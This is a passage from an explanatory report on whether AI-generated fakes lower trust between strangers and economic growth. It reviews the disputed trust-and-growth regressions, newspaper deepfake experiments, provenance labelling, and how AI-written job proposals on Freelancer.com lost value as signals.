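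Müller and colleagues also found many anomalies in the 2000 round of the World Values Survey, which Algan and Cahuc had used to compare descendants with people in the home countries. With more reliable rounds, inherited trust for 1935 was much less closely related to trust in the home country. The small samples are a more serious problem than this weak match, which Algan and Cahuc had expected, because nobody can measure a change from 1935 without a good figure for 1935. Random errors usually make an effect look smaller, so they don't readily explain a large one, but with only 24 countries of origin, a few bad figures can change the result a lot. Müller and colleagues did not challenge the link between inherited trust and growth.

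*A replication of "Inherited Trust and Growth"* (Eder, 2018) traces a possible bias in Algan and Cahuc's study to the dates of its variables. To explain incomes in 2000, Algan and Cahuc adjusted for incomes in 1935, but the trust that families took to America could date from as late as 1975. Anything that happened between 1935 and 1975 could have changed both trust and income.

In a longer version of the replication, part of his doctoral thesis, Eder imagines two groups of countries that start out identical, in a world where trust has no effect on income. A war leaves people in one group poorer and less trusting. Some of them emigrate and pass their distrust on to their children. Decades later, the countries that fought are still poorer because income recovers slowly. A regression that adjusts only for prewar income will show low inherited trust alongside low income, making distrust look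 like the cause of the poverty.

Country fixed effects don't solve this, because they control only for a country's permanent features, and a war is not permanent. War is a plausible example, since Algan and Cahuc themselves suggested that the world wars had damaged trust in much of Europe but not in Sweden.

Eder works out the size of the bias. When trust has no true effect, his formula reduces to

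estimated effect of trust = income shock per point of inherited trust × share of the shock that persists

Suppose that trust had no effect on income, but that after the war each extra point of inherited trust went with $400 more income, and 60% of this difference remained in 2000. The regression would still estimate an effect of $240 a point, almost exactly the $239 that Algan and Cahuc found. The $400 and 60% are invented but unremarkable figures.

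Algan and Cahuc partly guarded against this by repeating the analysis with gaps of at least 50 and 75 years between a family's departure and the income they were explaining. Longer gaps bring the date of the trust closer to the date of the earlier income, which leaves less time for a shock between them. Algan and Cahuc still found an effect of trust. But Eder found two mistakes in these checks. Algan and Cahuc had left out a constant that regressions of this type need. They had also mixed up dates, so the income they labelled 1870 was from 1820 for some countries and from 1900–1909 for Russia and Yugoslavia.

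In Algan and Cahuc's check with a 50-year gap, the original estimate was about $149 for each point of inherited trust. Correcting either mistake lowered the estimate, and correcting both reduced it to minus $8. The check no longer supports their result. It doesn't refute the result either, because it uses only 32 observations and the standard error is about $84, so the corrected data are also compatible with an effect as large as the original.

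The same corrections barely changed the main results. The more serious problem with those results is the mismatched dates. In the published replication, Eder reestimated the main equation with consistent dates and found no effect that was statistically significant or large enough to matter economically. In the thesis, he reports that the original result appears only under a narrow range of assumptions and disappears when he adds the newest rounds of the General Social Survey.

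Algan and Cahuc could reply that adjusting for more recent income goes too far. If trust makes a country richer over several generations, the later income already includes part of the benefit, and adjusting for that income removes it from the estimate. Eder acknowledges a version of this problem, since the original paper was about long-term growth and trust changes slowly. Even so, his replication leaves the best-known causal estimate with little support.

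### Doubts about the survey answers and the instruments

Alex Nowrasteh and Andrew Forrester of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reject the research more broadly. In *Trust Doesn't Explain Regional U.S. Economic Development* (2019), they complain that economists went straight to statistics without a theory connecting trust to the growth of a whole economy. This is overstated, since Zak and Knack's model of savers and brokers is such a theory, but most later studies make little use of it.

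Their criticism of the data is stronger. Iran's trust share was 65.3% in one round of the World Values Survey and 10.6% in the next. Even in the United States, Nowrasteh and Forrester found that results from the World Values Survey and the General Social Survey differed for the same question at about the same time, by nearly 14 points in 1990–93, 7.2 points in 2005–09 and 3.6 points in 2010–14. An economist who switched from one survey to the other could mistake the difference for a real fall or rise in trust.

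Nowrasteh and Forrester also question whether survey answers about trust predict behavior. In the trust game, a player receives $5 and decides how much to send to a stranger. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the stranger decides how much to return. Sending money is supposed to show trust, and returning it to show trustworthiness. In one comparison they cite, 74% of Swedes and 41% of Tanzanians said most people can be trusted, yet the two groups played the game very similarly. In a study of small loans in Peruvian villages, people's answers predicted whether they would repay but not whether they would behave trustingly.

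The Peruvian result fits the lost-wallet experiment, where the share of people who said they trusted others predicted how many people reported a wallet. Both results suggest that the survey question measures something real, which may be honesty as much as trust.

Nowrasteh and Forrester also argue that nobody has found a valid instrument for trust or is likely to. They give the example of self-government in medieval Italian towns, which Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales had proposed as a historical source of civic habits. Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales acknowledged in 2011 that a free city may also have accumulated other assets that still make it richer.

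The effects of education and good government on growth are as hard to isolate as the effect of trust, so economists could say little about what makes countries grow if they applied a standard this strict. That is a fair defense of studying trust, but it doesn't make the trust coefficient any more reliable as a forecast.

### Trust and growth in American regions

Comparing regions of one country avoids some of these problems, since people share a language and a federal government and answer the same survey. Forrester and Nowrasteh (2023), in *Trust plays no role in regional U.S. economic development*, found no statistically significant relationship between trust and economic output across American regions from 1972 to 2018.

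In the 2019 version, Nowrasteh and Forrester divided the country into the Census Bureau's nine groups of states. They tested whether income per person grew faster in a region after a year in which more of its people trusted others, adjusting for permanent differences between regions and for nationwide changes over time. The estimates were close to zero with both yearly data and data from every second year.

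This is weaker evidence than the title suggests. In the early surveys, measured trust in many of the regions often rose or fell by 10 points from one year to the next. Much of that must be chance, because each region supplies only a fraction of the respondents. Nowrasteh and Forrester acknowledge that such random error pushes the estimated effect of trust towards zero even when there is a real effect. Adjusting for national ups and downs also removes the long decline in trust that all the regions shared. If trust raises income by encouraging investment, as Zak and Knack believe, one year may be too short for the effect to appear.

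Dincer and Uslaner reached the opposite conclusion in 2010, reporting that more trusting American states grew faster. Nowrasteh and Forrester object that the study relied on only two snapshots from the 1990s and that state GDP was not adjusted for population. Neither study settles the question, but the American data do not clearly confirm the effect that researchers found between countries.

### Roth's curve

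Roth tried to fix several of these problems at once. He assembled 392 observations from 75 countries, measured trust before growth, and compared each country with itself over time. When he looked for a straight-line relationship, in which every extra point of trust has the same effect, he found nothing significant. A curve fitted better:

contribution to yearly growth = 0.119 × trust share − 0.00134 × trust share²

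At low levels of trust the first term dominates, and more trust goes with faster growth. The squared term gradually catches up. The effect of one more point is

0.119 − 0.00268 × trust share

which reaches zero at a trust share of 44.4%. Beyond that, more trust goes with slower growth. Of the 75 countries, 57 have average trust shares well below the peak, and only Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden are well above it.

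On this curve, the effect of an AI-driven loss of trust on growth differs greatly depending on how much trust a country starts with. The table shows the effect of a five-point fall in trust, calculated first from the curve and then from Roth's simpler fixed-effects estimate, which puts the peak at 33.3%.

| Fall in trust share | Change in yearly growth, peak at 44.4% | Change in yearly growth, peak at 33.3% |
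| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% to 15% | −0.36 points | −0.19 points |
| 30% to 25% | −0.23 points | −0.07 points |
| 40% to 35% | −0.09 points | +0.05 points |
| 65% to 60% | +0.24 points | +0.35 points |

A constant coefficient of 0.06 would give a loss of 0.30 points in every row. For a country with trust near 40%, the American average in Roth's data, his preferred curve implies less than a third of that loss, and the other curve implies a small gain. Whether losing trust would slow growth in such a country therefore depends on where the curve peaks.

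Roth's estimates of the peak vary with the method and the sample. His fixed-effects and difference estimates put it at 32.5% to 33.5%, and the system estimates he prefers put it at 44.4% or 46.2%. In his 2009 study of a smaller sample, it ranged from 30% to 53%. Leaving Eastern Europe out of the new data lowers it from 44.4% to 33%.

The preferred estimate uses the system generalized method of moments because ordinary fixed effects give biased results when a regression includes past income and covers only a few periods. The method uses earlier values of trust, income and education as instruments for later ones. This works only if the earlier values have no separate influence on today's growth. That assumption fails if distrust 15 years ago weakened the courts and the courts are still slowing growth.

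Too many instruments can also make the standard test of their validity meaningless. Roth got a perfect score on this test with 141 instruments, which he recognized as a warning sign. He got a more believable result after cutting the number to 86, but he still had more instruments than countries, which many econometricians would consider too many.

Roth's trust data also weaken the evidence that trust came before growth. He filled gaps between surveys by drawing a straight line from one to the next. If a country held surveys in 1995 and 2005, its figure for 2000 is halfway between the two results. Roth then used that figure to explain growth from 2001 to 2005, even though it depends partly on answers given in 2005.

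The choice of countries matters even more. With all 110 countries for which Roth had data, the curve is not statistically significant. It becomes significant once he removes four oil producers and 31 countries that he classifies as neither free markets nor democracies. He reasonably argues that trust plays little part in an economy where the authorities control transactions. But the 31 include China, Indonesia and Egypt, so the curve cannot be a general rule, and a reader has to accept his classification to accept the result.

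The curve also loses significance when Roth adjusts for trade or for economic and financial globalization. He suggests that people in very open economies become overconfident and financial crises follow. Openness could equally affect growth itself and happen to be correlated with trust. These regressions use 106 instruments and get near-perfect scores on the same validity test, so they are not strong evidence for either explanation.

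The downward half of the curve is particularly uncertain because it depends heavily on a few rich northern European countries, although removing Norway, the most trusting, doesn't change the result. Commenters on a post about Roth's 2009 study on the blog Econlib suggested that development both raises trust and slows growth, because rich countries have less catching up to do. Roth adjusts for starting income, which answers part of this objection. He also notes that GDP figures may miss some of the investment in knowledge that these countries specialize in. Another commenter argued that most of the change in a country's trust over time is measurement error, in which case no method that relies on those changes will work well.

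### What survives

Trust and income are clearly correlated. Brückner cites a later review by Algan and Cahuc in which differences in trust account for about a fifth of the variation in income per person among 106 countries. The critics have shown that this figure cannot be taken as the effect of trust on income. But they have not shown that the effect is zero, and several of their tests are too imprecise to rule out a substantial effect.

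When newer studies find an effect, it is usually smaller than in the early studies. Berggren and colleagues' average coefficient was about half the earlier figures. When Roth excludes observations with trust shares above 44.4%, he finds a straight-line relationship instead of a curve, with a coefficient of 0.035. His estimate is similar to Berggren and colleagues' average, but the two come from different methods and both have some of the problems described above.

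For countries with low or moderate trust, a coefficient of about 0.03 is therefore easier to defend than 0.06 or 0.08, and zero remains possible. For the most trusting countries, it is uncertain whether the coefficient is even positive. More regressions on the same surveys are unlikely to reduce this uncertainty much. Events that damaged trust in one place but not in similar places nearby offer a more direct test of whether trust affects growth.

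## The case that people and markets will adapt to synthetic content

People who expect synthetic content to do little economic harm give two reasons. The first is that adults rarely change their minds about whether to trust strangers, so even many fakes would barely lower the share of people who do. The second is that when fakes make reliable sources scarce, customers value those sources more and businesses find ways to supply them. The second reason would matter even if trust fell, because two firms that can check each other cheaply may have little need for trust.

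### How stable trust is

The political scientist Eric Uslaner argues that people learn generalized trust early in life, mostly from their parents, and that later experience rarely changes it. The economist Christian Bjørnskov has treated each country's level of trust as roughly constant over time. On this view, someone raised to trust strangers who then loses money to a voice-cloning scam will blame the criminal and keep trusting everyone else. Other researchers think trust responds to experience throughout life, which would give AI more opportunity to damage it.

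*How persistent is generalised trust* compares the two theories using a British survey of the same people over time. The results favor Uslaner's theory, because people's trust was fairly stable and the changes in it were temporary. That is reassuring if AI causes a single shock, such as a wave of scams that police and banks eventually stop, but less so if the fakes keep coming, because trust may not recover while they continue.

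Roth disputes the idea that whole countries are stable. For each of his 75 countries, he calculated how much the trust share varied between 1980 and 2015 compared with its average:

coefficient of variation = standard deviation ÷ average trust share × 100

The standard deviation is roughly how far a country's figures typically lie from their average. In Greece it was 12.8 points, about 45% of the average trust share of 28.2%. This coefficient was only 4.6% in Japan and averaged 15.6% across all 75 countries. Roth considers anything above 10% substantial, and 52 countries exceeded that. He concludes that Uslaner and Bjørnskov are wrong that trust is stable, and objects that economists have used their claim to justify not comparing countries with themselves over time.

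The 15.6% figure is the standard deviation as a percentage of the average trust share, which makes the variation sound larger than it is. The standard deviation itself is typically about 3.8 percentage points. Brazil's figure is 27.4% because so few Brazilians trust strangers that a standard deviation of 2 points is a large fraction of the average. Norway's figure is only 7%, although its standard deviation is 4.8 points, more than twice Brazil's.

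Some of the variation is also noise. With 1,000 respondents and a true trust share of 28%, sampling error would produce a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, and differences between survey programs add more. But noise doesn't easily explain sustained changes in one direction, such as the Netherlands' gain of 17 points or Portugal's loss of 10.

Even these large changes were slow. The Netherlands gained about half a point a year, and Greece lost an average of 1.3 points a year over three decades that ended in a debt crisis. Roth's data would not show a sudden drop that soon reversed, because he has only one figure every five years and estimated some of them. Still, the data suggest that AI could plausibly lower a country's trust share by a few points in a decade, and that a much faster fall would be unusual.

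Uslaner and Roth could both be partly right, because a country's trust can change even if no adult changes his mind. Suppose AI has no effect on today's adults but makes everyone who grows up with it 10 percentage points less likely to trust strangers. About a sixth of the adult population turns over in ten years, so the share of adults who trust strangers would fall by less than 2 points in the first decade and take about 60 years to fall by the full 10. If experience also changes trust in adulthood, the same fall could happen much sooner. That trust forms early is therefore a better reason to expect a slow effect than to expect none.

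### What happened when a newspaper showed its readers fakes

The economist Filipe Campante has a different reason for optimism. He says in beSpacific's *Trusted news sites may benefit in an internet full of AI-generated fakes* that if trustworthiness "becomes really scarce, then it becomes very valuable." *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea with the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* (SZ), a large German newspaper.

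In their model, readers want accurate news, and every outlet makes some errors. The size of these errors is the outlet's variance. AI adds an amount Δ to the variance of an ordinary outlet. A trustworthy outlet catches some of the fakes, so AI adds only a fraction α of that amount:

ordinary outlet: new variance = old variance + Δ

trustworthy outlet: new variance = old variance + α × Δ

Suppose a good newspaper starts with a variance of 2, its rival starts with 4, Δ is 6 and α is one third. The newspaper's variance rises to 4 and the rival's to 10. Readers are right to trust the newspaper less, but its advantage over the rival has grown from 2 to 6, so they have more reason to read it. If the newspaper caught no fakes, α would be 1, its advantage would stay at 2, and demand for it would fall.

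The experiment ran in February and March 2025 with 17,199 participants, nearly all of them subscribers. Half, chosen at random, saw three pairs of pictures and had to identify which picture in each pair was AI-generated. The others saw only real pictures and had to name the countries where they were taken. The AI quiz was very hard, and participants got 28% of the answers right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among the four options.

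The AI quiz increased concern about misinformation by 0.3 standard deviations. Average trust in SZ, other German news organizations and three social media platforms fell by 0.1 standard deviations, roughly enough to move a typical reader from the 50th percentile to the 46th. Trust in SZ alone also fell, but only by about 0.02 on a scale that goes up to 3.

Readers who had taken the AI quiz nevertheless made 2.5% more daily visits to SZ's website over the next three days. After five months, about a third fewer of them had canceled their subscriptions. Few people cancel in five months, so the share who stayed rose by about 1.1 percentage points, or 35 to 40 people among the roughly 6,000 whose subscriptions the researchers could track.

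More detailed results that Campante and colleagues presented in July 2026 make the effect look narrower. The increase in visits was no longer statistically significant after five days. It came from people who already read SZ heavily, while light readers did not change their habits. The amount readers said they would pay for news did not change either. The experiment therefore shows that a warning about fakes can keep existing customers, but not that it makes people pay more.

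The loss of trust may not have lasted. Campante and colleagues surveyed a different sample in February 2026 and found no effect on concern about misinformation or on trust in news. That fits the view that people soon return to their usual level of trust, although the quiz was a single warning lasting about four minutes.

A larger trial took place in autumn 2025. According to its registration, *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (2025), the researchers divided SZ subscribers into three groups of about 50,000. One group received an email with an article and quiz on recognizing deepfake videos, another received an email with a link to an ordinary SZ story, and the third received no email. This trial should measure cancellations much more precisely because of its size, though many subscribers will have ignored the email. The July 2026 presentation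 included no results from it.

A British experiment suggests that honest outlets may not always benefit. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand* (2025), Adena, Alabrese and colleagues showed 2,870 adults the same news article with either a real photograph or a closely matched AI image. Of those who saw the real photograph without a credit, 47% said AI had made it. Crediting the photographer reduced this only to 43%. People who thought the picture was AI-generated were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the outlet's newsletter, even when the picture was real.

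Participants were not randomly assigned to believe the picture was fake, and they gave their opinion of it after deciding about the newsletter, so some may have called it fake because they already disliked the outlet. But if readers do punish outlets for real photographs they mistake for fakes, checking every photograph will not fully protect a newspaper's reputation. In terms of Campante's model, a low α helps an outlet only if readers can see that it is low.

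Training might reduce such mistakes. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025) tested five short lessons on 1,200 Americans. The lessons improved people's ability to distinguish real images from deepfakes by up to 13 percentage points, without making them more suspicious of real images. However, lessons that teach people to spot visible flaws will need updating as those flaws disappear.

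### Why a newspaper is not a stranger

In the registration for their first trial, *AI Misinformation and Trust in News* (2025), Campante and colleagues describe their subject as institutional trust. Their survey questions concerned news organizations and social media platforms. They did not set out to study generalized trust, so a fall of 0.1 standard deviations on their scale cannot be converted into points of trust share.

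SZ also has a famous name and a record that readers can judge, and it would lose business if it published fakes. Almost all the participants were already paying for it. A stranger selling a used car has no such record, and the buyer may never meet him again.

Fakes might lead readers to rely more on names they know because they have become warier of everyone else. The newspaper would then gain customers while generalized trust fell. Experiments on trust between individuals are better evidence on this than studies of news.

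### Reputation scores and protected payments

People can do business with strangers they don't much trust by reading reviews, demanding a guarantee, signing a detailed contract or asking for identification. These substitutes for trust are much older than generative AI, and the countries in the research on trust and growth already had them. The trust coefficients in that research therefore measure how growth varies with trust in economies that already use contracts and courts. For AI to do less harm than the coefficients imply, the substitutes would have to become better, cheaper or more common.

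Freelancer.com, where workers bid for short jobs with a price and a written proposal, shows how people switch from one kind of evidence to another. Tailoring a proposal to a job used to take effort, and abler workers put in more, so employers could use proposals to help judge ability. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied coding jobs with bids of $30 to $250. Before large language models such as ChatGPT became common, a proposal one standard deviation more tailored to the job raised a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26. Afterwards, employers valued tailored proposals much less, and the proposals no longer predicted whether the worker would complete the job.

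Employers began to pay more attention to reputation after the website gave some members a tool in April 2023 that writes a tailored proposal with one click. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) examined more than 5 million proposals from before and after the launch. The correlation between a tailored proposal and a reply from the employer fell by 52%. The correlation between replies and workers' reputation scores, which reflect past reviews, rose by 22%. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, wages or the share of jobs completed, though they call this result preliminary.

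Galdin and Silbert estimated the effect of losing proposals as evidence by modeling the market before AI and then removing the proposals from the model. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Wages fell by 5%, and the combined benefit to workers and employers fell by 1%. Employers could still see reputations, but these and other visible characteristics explained only about 3% of the differences in ability.

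The two studies are compatible. Cui and colleagues observed the first five months after the launch, when the tool wrote about 17% of proposals, whereas Galdin and Silbert simulated a market in which proposals had become useless. Both support the view that markets can adapt with modest losses. The losses might be larger where more money is at stake. Freelancer.com handles payments and usually divides them into stages, so an employer who splits a $200 job into four equal stages risks only $50 at a time. A company choosing a finance director cannot limit its risk so easily.

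Relying on reputation also makes it harder for newcomers to start out. A talented coder without reviews could once prove herself with a good proposal, and Cui and colleagues warn that the shift to reputation scores may favor established workers. Campante and colleagues expect something similar in news. When outlets in their model could choose their prices and how much to spend on catching fakes, the most trustworthy outlets gained market power and could charge more. If new businesses struggle to win their first customers, an economy could lose competition and innovation even if the trust share stayed the same, though neither study measured such a loss.

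Fraudsters can fake reputations too, since AI writes false reviews as easily as it writes proposals. Websites then have to pay to check reviews, and they pass at least some of that cost on to customers.

### Proof of identity and origin

A bank that can no longer trust a familiar face on a video call could ask for an official digital identity instead. The European Union is preparing a wallet app that will let people identify themselves with digital documents backed by government registers. Member states had until December 24, 2026 to introduce it, but Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported in September that 24 of the 27 would miss the deadline. In Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026), a Latvian official said practically no country would be ready in time. Because the wallet will be optional, its usefulness will depend on how many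 people and businesses adopt it.

The most prominent system for pictures, sound and video comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Google, Microsoft and Meta. A camera, an editing program or a publisher attaches a digitally signed record of where a file came from and how it has changed. If someone alters the record, software should detect that the signature no longer matches.

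*Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report by Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), explains that a valid signature identifies who signed a picture file but does not prove that the picture is truthful. Viewers must still decide whether to trust the signer, which is easy if the signer is a well-known newspaper and much harder if it is an unknown seller.

More organizations are adopting the system. The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026) reported that TikTok had joined the group's steering committee. The British government is testing the signed records on some of its content, according to Government Communications' *Content Credentials* (2026). OpenAI's public tool checks for these records and for hidden watermarks, but it recognizes only content made with OpenAI's products.

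Social media platforms have been slow to show this information to users. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, posted 516 AI-generated images and videos on five platforms in 2025, and the platforms correctly labeled only about a third. Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 items (*AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*), and every platform except Instagram had improved. LinkedIn and Pinterest labeled 67%, YouTube about half, TikTok about a third, and Instagram 15 of 105.

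Labeling synthetic content can work well when companies cooperate. In Indicator's March test, LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labeled everything made with OpenAI's models, as IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, points out. But Indicator used tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI, which have all promised to mark their output, and a fraudster can choose a tool that adds no marks.

The signed records also have security problems. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) found that forged files can pass as valid, approved checking programs sometimes disagree about the same picture, and some genuine files can no longer be verified after a few months. They consider the approach promising but advise against relying on it yet for financial disclosures, journalism or legal evidence. C2PA adopted some of their suggestions in January 2026, but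 the version it released in April addressed none of their remaining concerns.

Even a secure system would not solve the problem of unsigned files. Screenshots and most uploads remove the record, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). A missing record could therefore mean that someone is hiding a fake, or only that a friend forwarded a holiday photo. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) argues that deterring people from removing records would require checkers to treat any file without one as suspect. Honest people with older cameras or no access to the system would then face more suspicion than they do now. Young and colleagues recognize this danger and ask companies to find ways to keep people from dismissing genuine but unsigned material.

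## Whether synthetic content lowers trust in strangers

AI would lower the trust share only if doubt about pictures, voices and messages became doubt about the strangers behind them. Someone who doubts an unsigned photograph may still trust most people. Ferrara describes two reactions to synthetic content: disbelieving even genuine evidence and believing the fakes. The first would probably lower the trust share, while the second might leave it unchanged until people found out they had been fooled. Ferrara's cases of fraud and election manipulation cannot show which reaction is more common.

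### Trust in speakers who use filters and avatars

Navajas Fernández, Hancock and Jakesch (2026), in *Through the Looking-Glass*, tested whether people trust a stranger less when AI has altered how that stranger looks on video. They registered their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance, then ran two experiments with 2,000 American adults in total. Each participant watched six clips of about 40 seconds in which a stranger talked about someone they knew. Half of the stories were lies. The researchers took the clips from an existing collection of webcam recordings and placed them in Microsoft Teams to look like video calls.

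Each clip came in three versions. The first was the original recording. In the second, Teams smoothed the speaker's skin, adjusted the lighting and replaced the background. In the third, an animated avatar designed to resemble the speaker appeared instead. After each clip, participants said whether they thought the speaker was lying, how confident they were, and how trustworthy the speaker seemed.

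In the first experiment, each participant saw only one version. In the second, each saw two clips of every version, as in a meeting where some people use avatars and others don't. The table gives trustworthiness and confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, and figures in bold differ significantly from those for the original video.

| | Original | Retouched | Avatar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **One version per participant** | | | |
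| Trustworthiness | 0.51 | 0.50 | **0.49** |
| Confidence in own judgment | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Speakers judged truthful | 59.9% | 58.1% | 61.5% |
| Judgments that were correct | 52.3% | 51.1% | 54.1% |
| **Mixed versions** | | | |
| Trustworthiness | 0.50 | **0.48** | **0.42** |
| Confidence in own judgment | 0.57 | **0.56** | **0.53** |
| Speakers judged truthful | 59.7% | 57.6% | 57.7% |
| Judgments that were correct | 54.1% | 52.2% | 53.4% |

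The largest loss was 0.08, for avatars in the mixed experiment. That is about a third of one step on the participants' five-point scale, or 0.3 standard deviations. The loss for retouched video was about a quarter as large. When participants saw only avatars, the loss was about 0.025, roughly a third of that in the mixed experiment. Navajas Fernández and colleagues suggest that an avatar among ordinary faces stands out more and violates people's expectations of how a speaker should look.

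The small avatar effect in the first experiment is also less certain. The researchers planned to recruit 1,000 people, but doubled the number after seeing from the first 1,000 answers that differences in accuracy would be hard to interpret. Adding participants after looking at the data makes chance findings more likely, and this effect only narrowly passed the significance test. The effect in the mixed experiment is too clear for this to matter.

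Participants trusted avatars less but did not call them liars more often. They were also no worse at detecting lies, although their accuracy with the original videos was already close to the 50% expected from guessing. The experiments could usually detect a change of 3 to 5 percentage points in accuracy, so a smaller change is possible. Participants also reported relying on different cues. With the original videos, 42% named gaze and eye contact among the main influences on their judgment, compared with 17% for avatars. The share who named fluent speech rose from 33% with the original videos to 52% with avatars.

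Navajas Fernández and colleagues explain the difference between trust and belief by treating trust as an attitude to a person and belief as a judgment about a statement. The distinction matters for the economic argument because savers in Zak and Knack's model spend time checking on brokers they expect to cheat. A customer who feels uneasy about an avatar but still believes what it says might not check any more than before.

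Ratings of speakers in unaltered videos are the most useful evidence on generalized trust. Participants who also saw avatars and retouched faces rated these speakers at 0.499, compared with 0.51 among participants who saw only unaltered videos. The difference is not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 0.03 to a tiny gain. Participants gave lower ratings to speakers who used AI, but seeing those speakers lowered their ratings of the others little, if at all.

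That is mildly reassuring, but these participants knew whom to suspect. In the mixed experiment they reported seeing 2.2 avatars on average, when the true number was two. Navajas Fernández and colleagues connect their result to the Replicant Effect, which Jakesch and coauthors named in a 2019 study. When human and AI-generated text were mixed, people had less trust in those they suspected of using AI. A good deepfake is hard to identify, so the doubt that participants directed at avatars here might extend to everyone on a call.

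The experiments measured trust in one speaker at a time, immediately after each clip, with no follow-up, so it is unknown whether the unease lasted even a day. The avatars were also not meant to deceive, and seeing a stranger who openly appears as a cartoon is a different experience from seeing a criminal who impersonates one's boss.

### When doubt spreads to genuine content

Deepfakes can lower trust in a message. *Is Seeing Believing?* (Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments from 2023. In the last one, 365 Americans watched a seven-minute lesson about viruses from a presenter they didn't know. The presenter had a synthetic face, a synthetic voice, both or neither, depending on the group. Flaws in the deepfakes made the lesson seem less accurate, authentic and believable, though people learned about as much from it.

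AI may not have caused the drop in credibility. In the other two experiments, the researchers used ordinary editing software to lay a faint, slightly mistimed copy of the picture over the original, and this also made the lesson less credible. Viewers may distrust any video that looks wrong. Wegmann and colleagues had expected fakes to lose credibility because they were harder to take in, but participants did not find them any harder, so the reason remains unclear. The researchers made the AI fakes with 2023 software that animated a small portrait, which they then pasted into the original video. If visible flaws caused the doubt, better software should reduce it. The experiments measured trust in one message, right after people had watched it.

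A flawless fake creates a different problem. A viewer who can't tell real from fake has only a general idea of how common fakes are:

chance that a video is genuine = 1 − share of such videos that are fake

Someone who thinks 5% of such videos are fake will give each one a 95% chance of being genuine. If a warning raises that estimate to 30%, they will give each video a 70% chance, including the real ones. By this reasoning, a warning that gives people no way to tell real videos from fake ones should harm honest and dishonest sources equally.

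The experiments on news fit this reasoning fairly well. The very hard *Süddeutsche Zeitung* quiz slightly lowered readers' trust in the news, and many people in the British experiment mistook a real photograph for a fake. But the short lessons made people better at spotting deepfakes without making them more suspicious of real images. Warnings may do less harm to trust when they come with a skill people can use, though the three experiments differ in too many ways to prove it. All three measured trust in images or news outlets.

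None of these experiments asked people, after they had seen synthetic content, whether most people can be trusted. Each instead measured something narrower. The missing experiment would be simple to design, but it would need a great many participants. A standard approximation for comparing two groups is

people needed in each group = 16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

where p is the trust share and d is the smallest difference worth detecting, both written as decimals. With a trust share of 34% and a difference of 1 point, the answer is about 36,000 people in each group. With 1,000 in each group, researchers could reliably detect only a fall of about 6 points. Asking the same people before and after would reduce the number needed, because most people give the same answer twice. But it might also remind them of their first answer.

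A single short exposure in an experiment is also very different from years of living with fakes. A 1-point fall in trust would be surprisingly large after one video but plausible after a decade.

### How cover letters lost their value

The job website Freelancer.com provides evidence from a real market over a longer period. Workers there submit written proposals, which work like cover letters. Galdin and Silbert interpret these proposals using the economist Michael Spence's 1973 idea that an action can reveal something about a person if it is easier for some people than for others. Tailoring a proposal to the job was easier for more able workers, so it could reveal their ability.

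Suppose half of 100 applicants are able. Of the 50 able ones, 60% write a tailored letter, and of the other 50, 20% do. The employer receives 40 tailored letters, 30 of them from able applicants. An applicant who sends a tailored letter therefore has a 75% chance of being able, compared with 33% for one who doesn't. Now suppose a free tool lets all 100 send a tailored letter. Each applicant then has a 50% chance of being able, so even a well-written letter doesn't help the employer choose.

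Before ChatGPT, workers put little effort into these letters, taking an average of about a minute and a half from opening a job post to applying. Galdin and Silbert had a language model score each letter from 0 to 18 for how well it fitted the job and showed relevant skills. Workers who took longer wrote higher-scoring letters and, if hired, were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. So the letters helped employers find people who would do the work.

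Letters written with the website's own AI tool scored 11.9 on average, compared with 5.2 for letters from before ChatGPT. Among the AI-written letters, those that took longer had lower scores. Employers used to be 30% to 40% more likely to hire a worker whose letter scored 3 points higher. That advantage began to shrink after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and fell to about 10% after the website launched its tool the following April.

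Galdin and Silbert also express these preferences in dollars. The table shows how much a worker bidding $30 to $250 for a job would have had to lower the bid to gain as much as from a one-standard-deviation improvement.

| | Before ChatGPT | Spring and summer 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More tailored letter | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Better reputation score | $27.96 | $46.24 |

The loss also affected people who wrote their own letters. Cui and colleagues could see which letters came from the tool, but employers could not. After the tool launched, tailoring predicted replies less well for both kinds of letter. The change appeared within a month and was larger among employers who had recently hired for similar work, perhaps because they knew better what applications used to look like. Applicants' own effort lost much of its value because employers could no longer distinguish it from the tool's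 output, much as a warning about fakes can make people doubt a genuine photograph.

Cui and colleagues found that this effect lasted throughout the five months after the launch, and in Galdin and Silbert's data tailored letters were still worth much less to employers in the summer of 2024. Employers on this website see AI-written letters whenever they advertise a job, whereas a newspaper reader can forget a quiz about fakes.

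Neither study shows that employers came to think worse of strangers. In the example above, the employer loses one way of telling able applicants from the rest, but she still believes that half of the applicants are able. The website's figures are consistent with this. More than 99.9% of applications came from workers the employer had never hired before, so nearly all came from strangers. After ChatGPT, the share of jobs for which employers hired someone was only 3% lower than before, and the completion rate was 1% lower.

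Employers' opinions of the average applicant could still fall later. Able workers who can no longer stand out may leave the website, and employers would then be right to trust the remaining applicants less. Galdin and Silbert's simulation can't test this, because it takes the number and type of applicants as given. The two studies measured the value of a signal in one market, and a market can lose an important signal while trust between strangers stays the same.

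### What victims of fraud may learn

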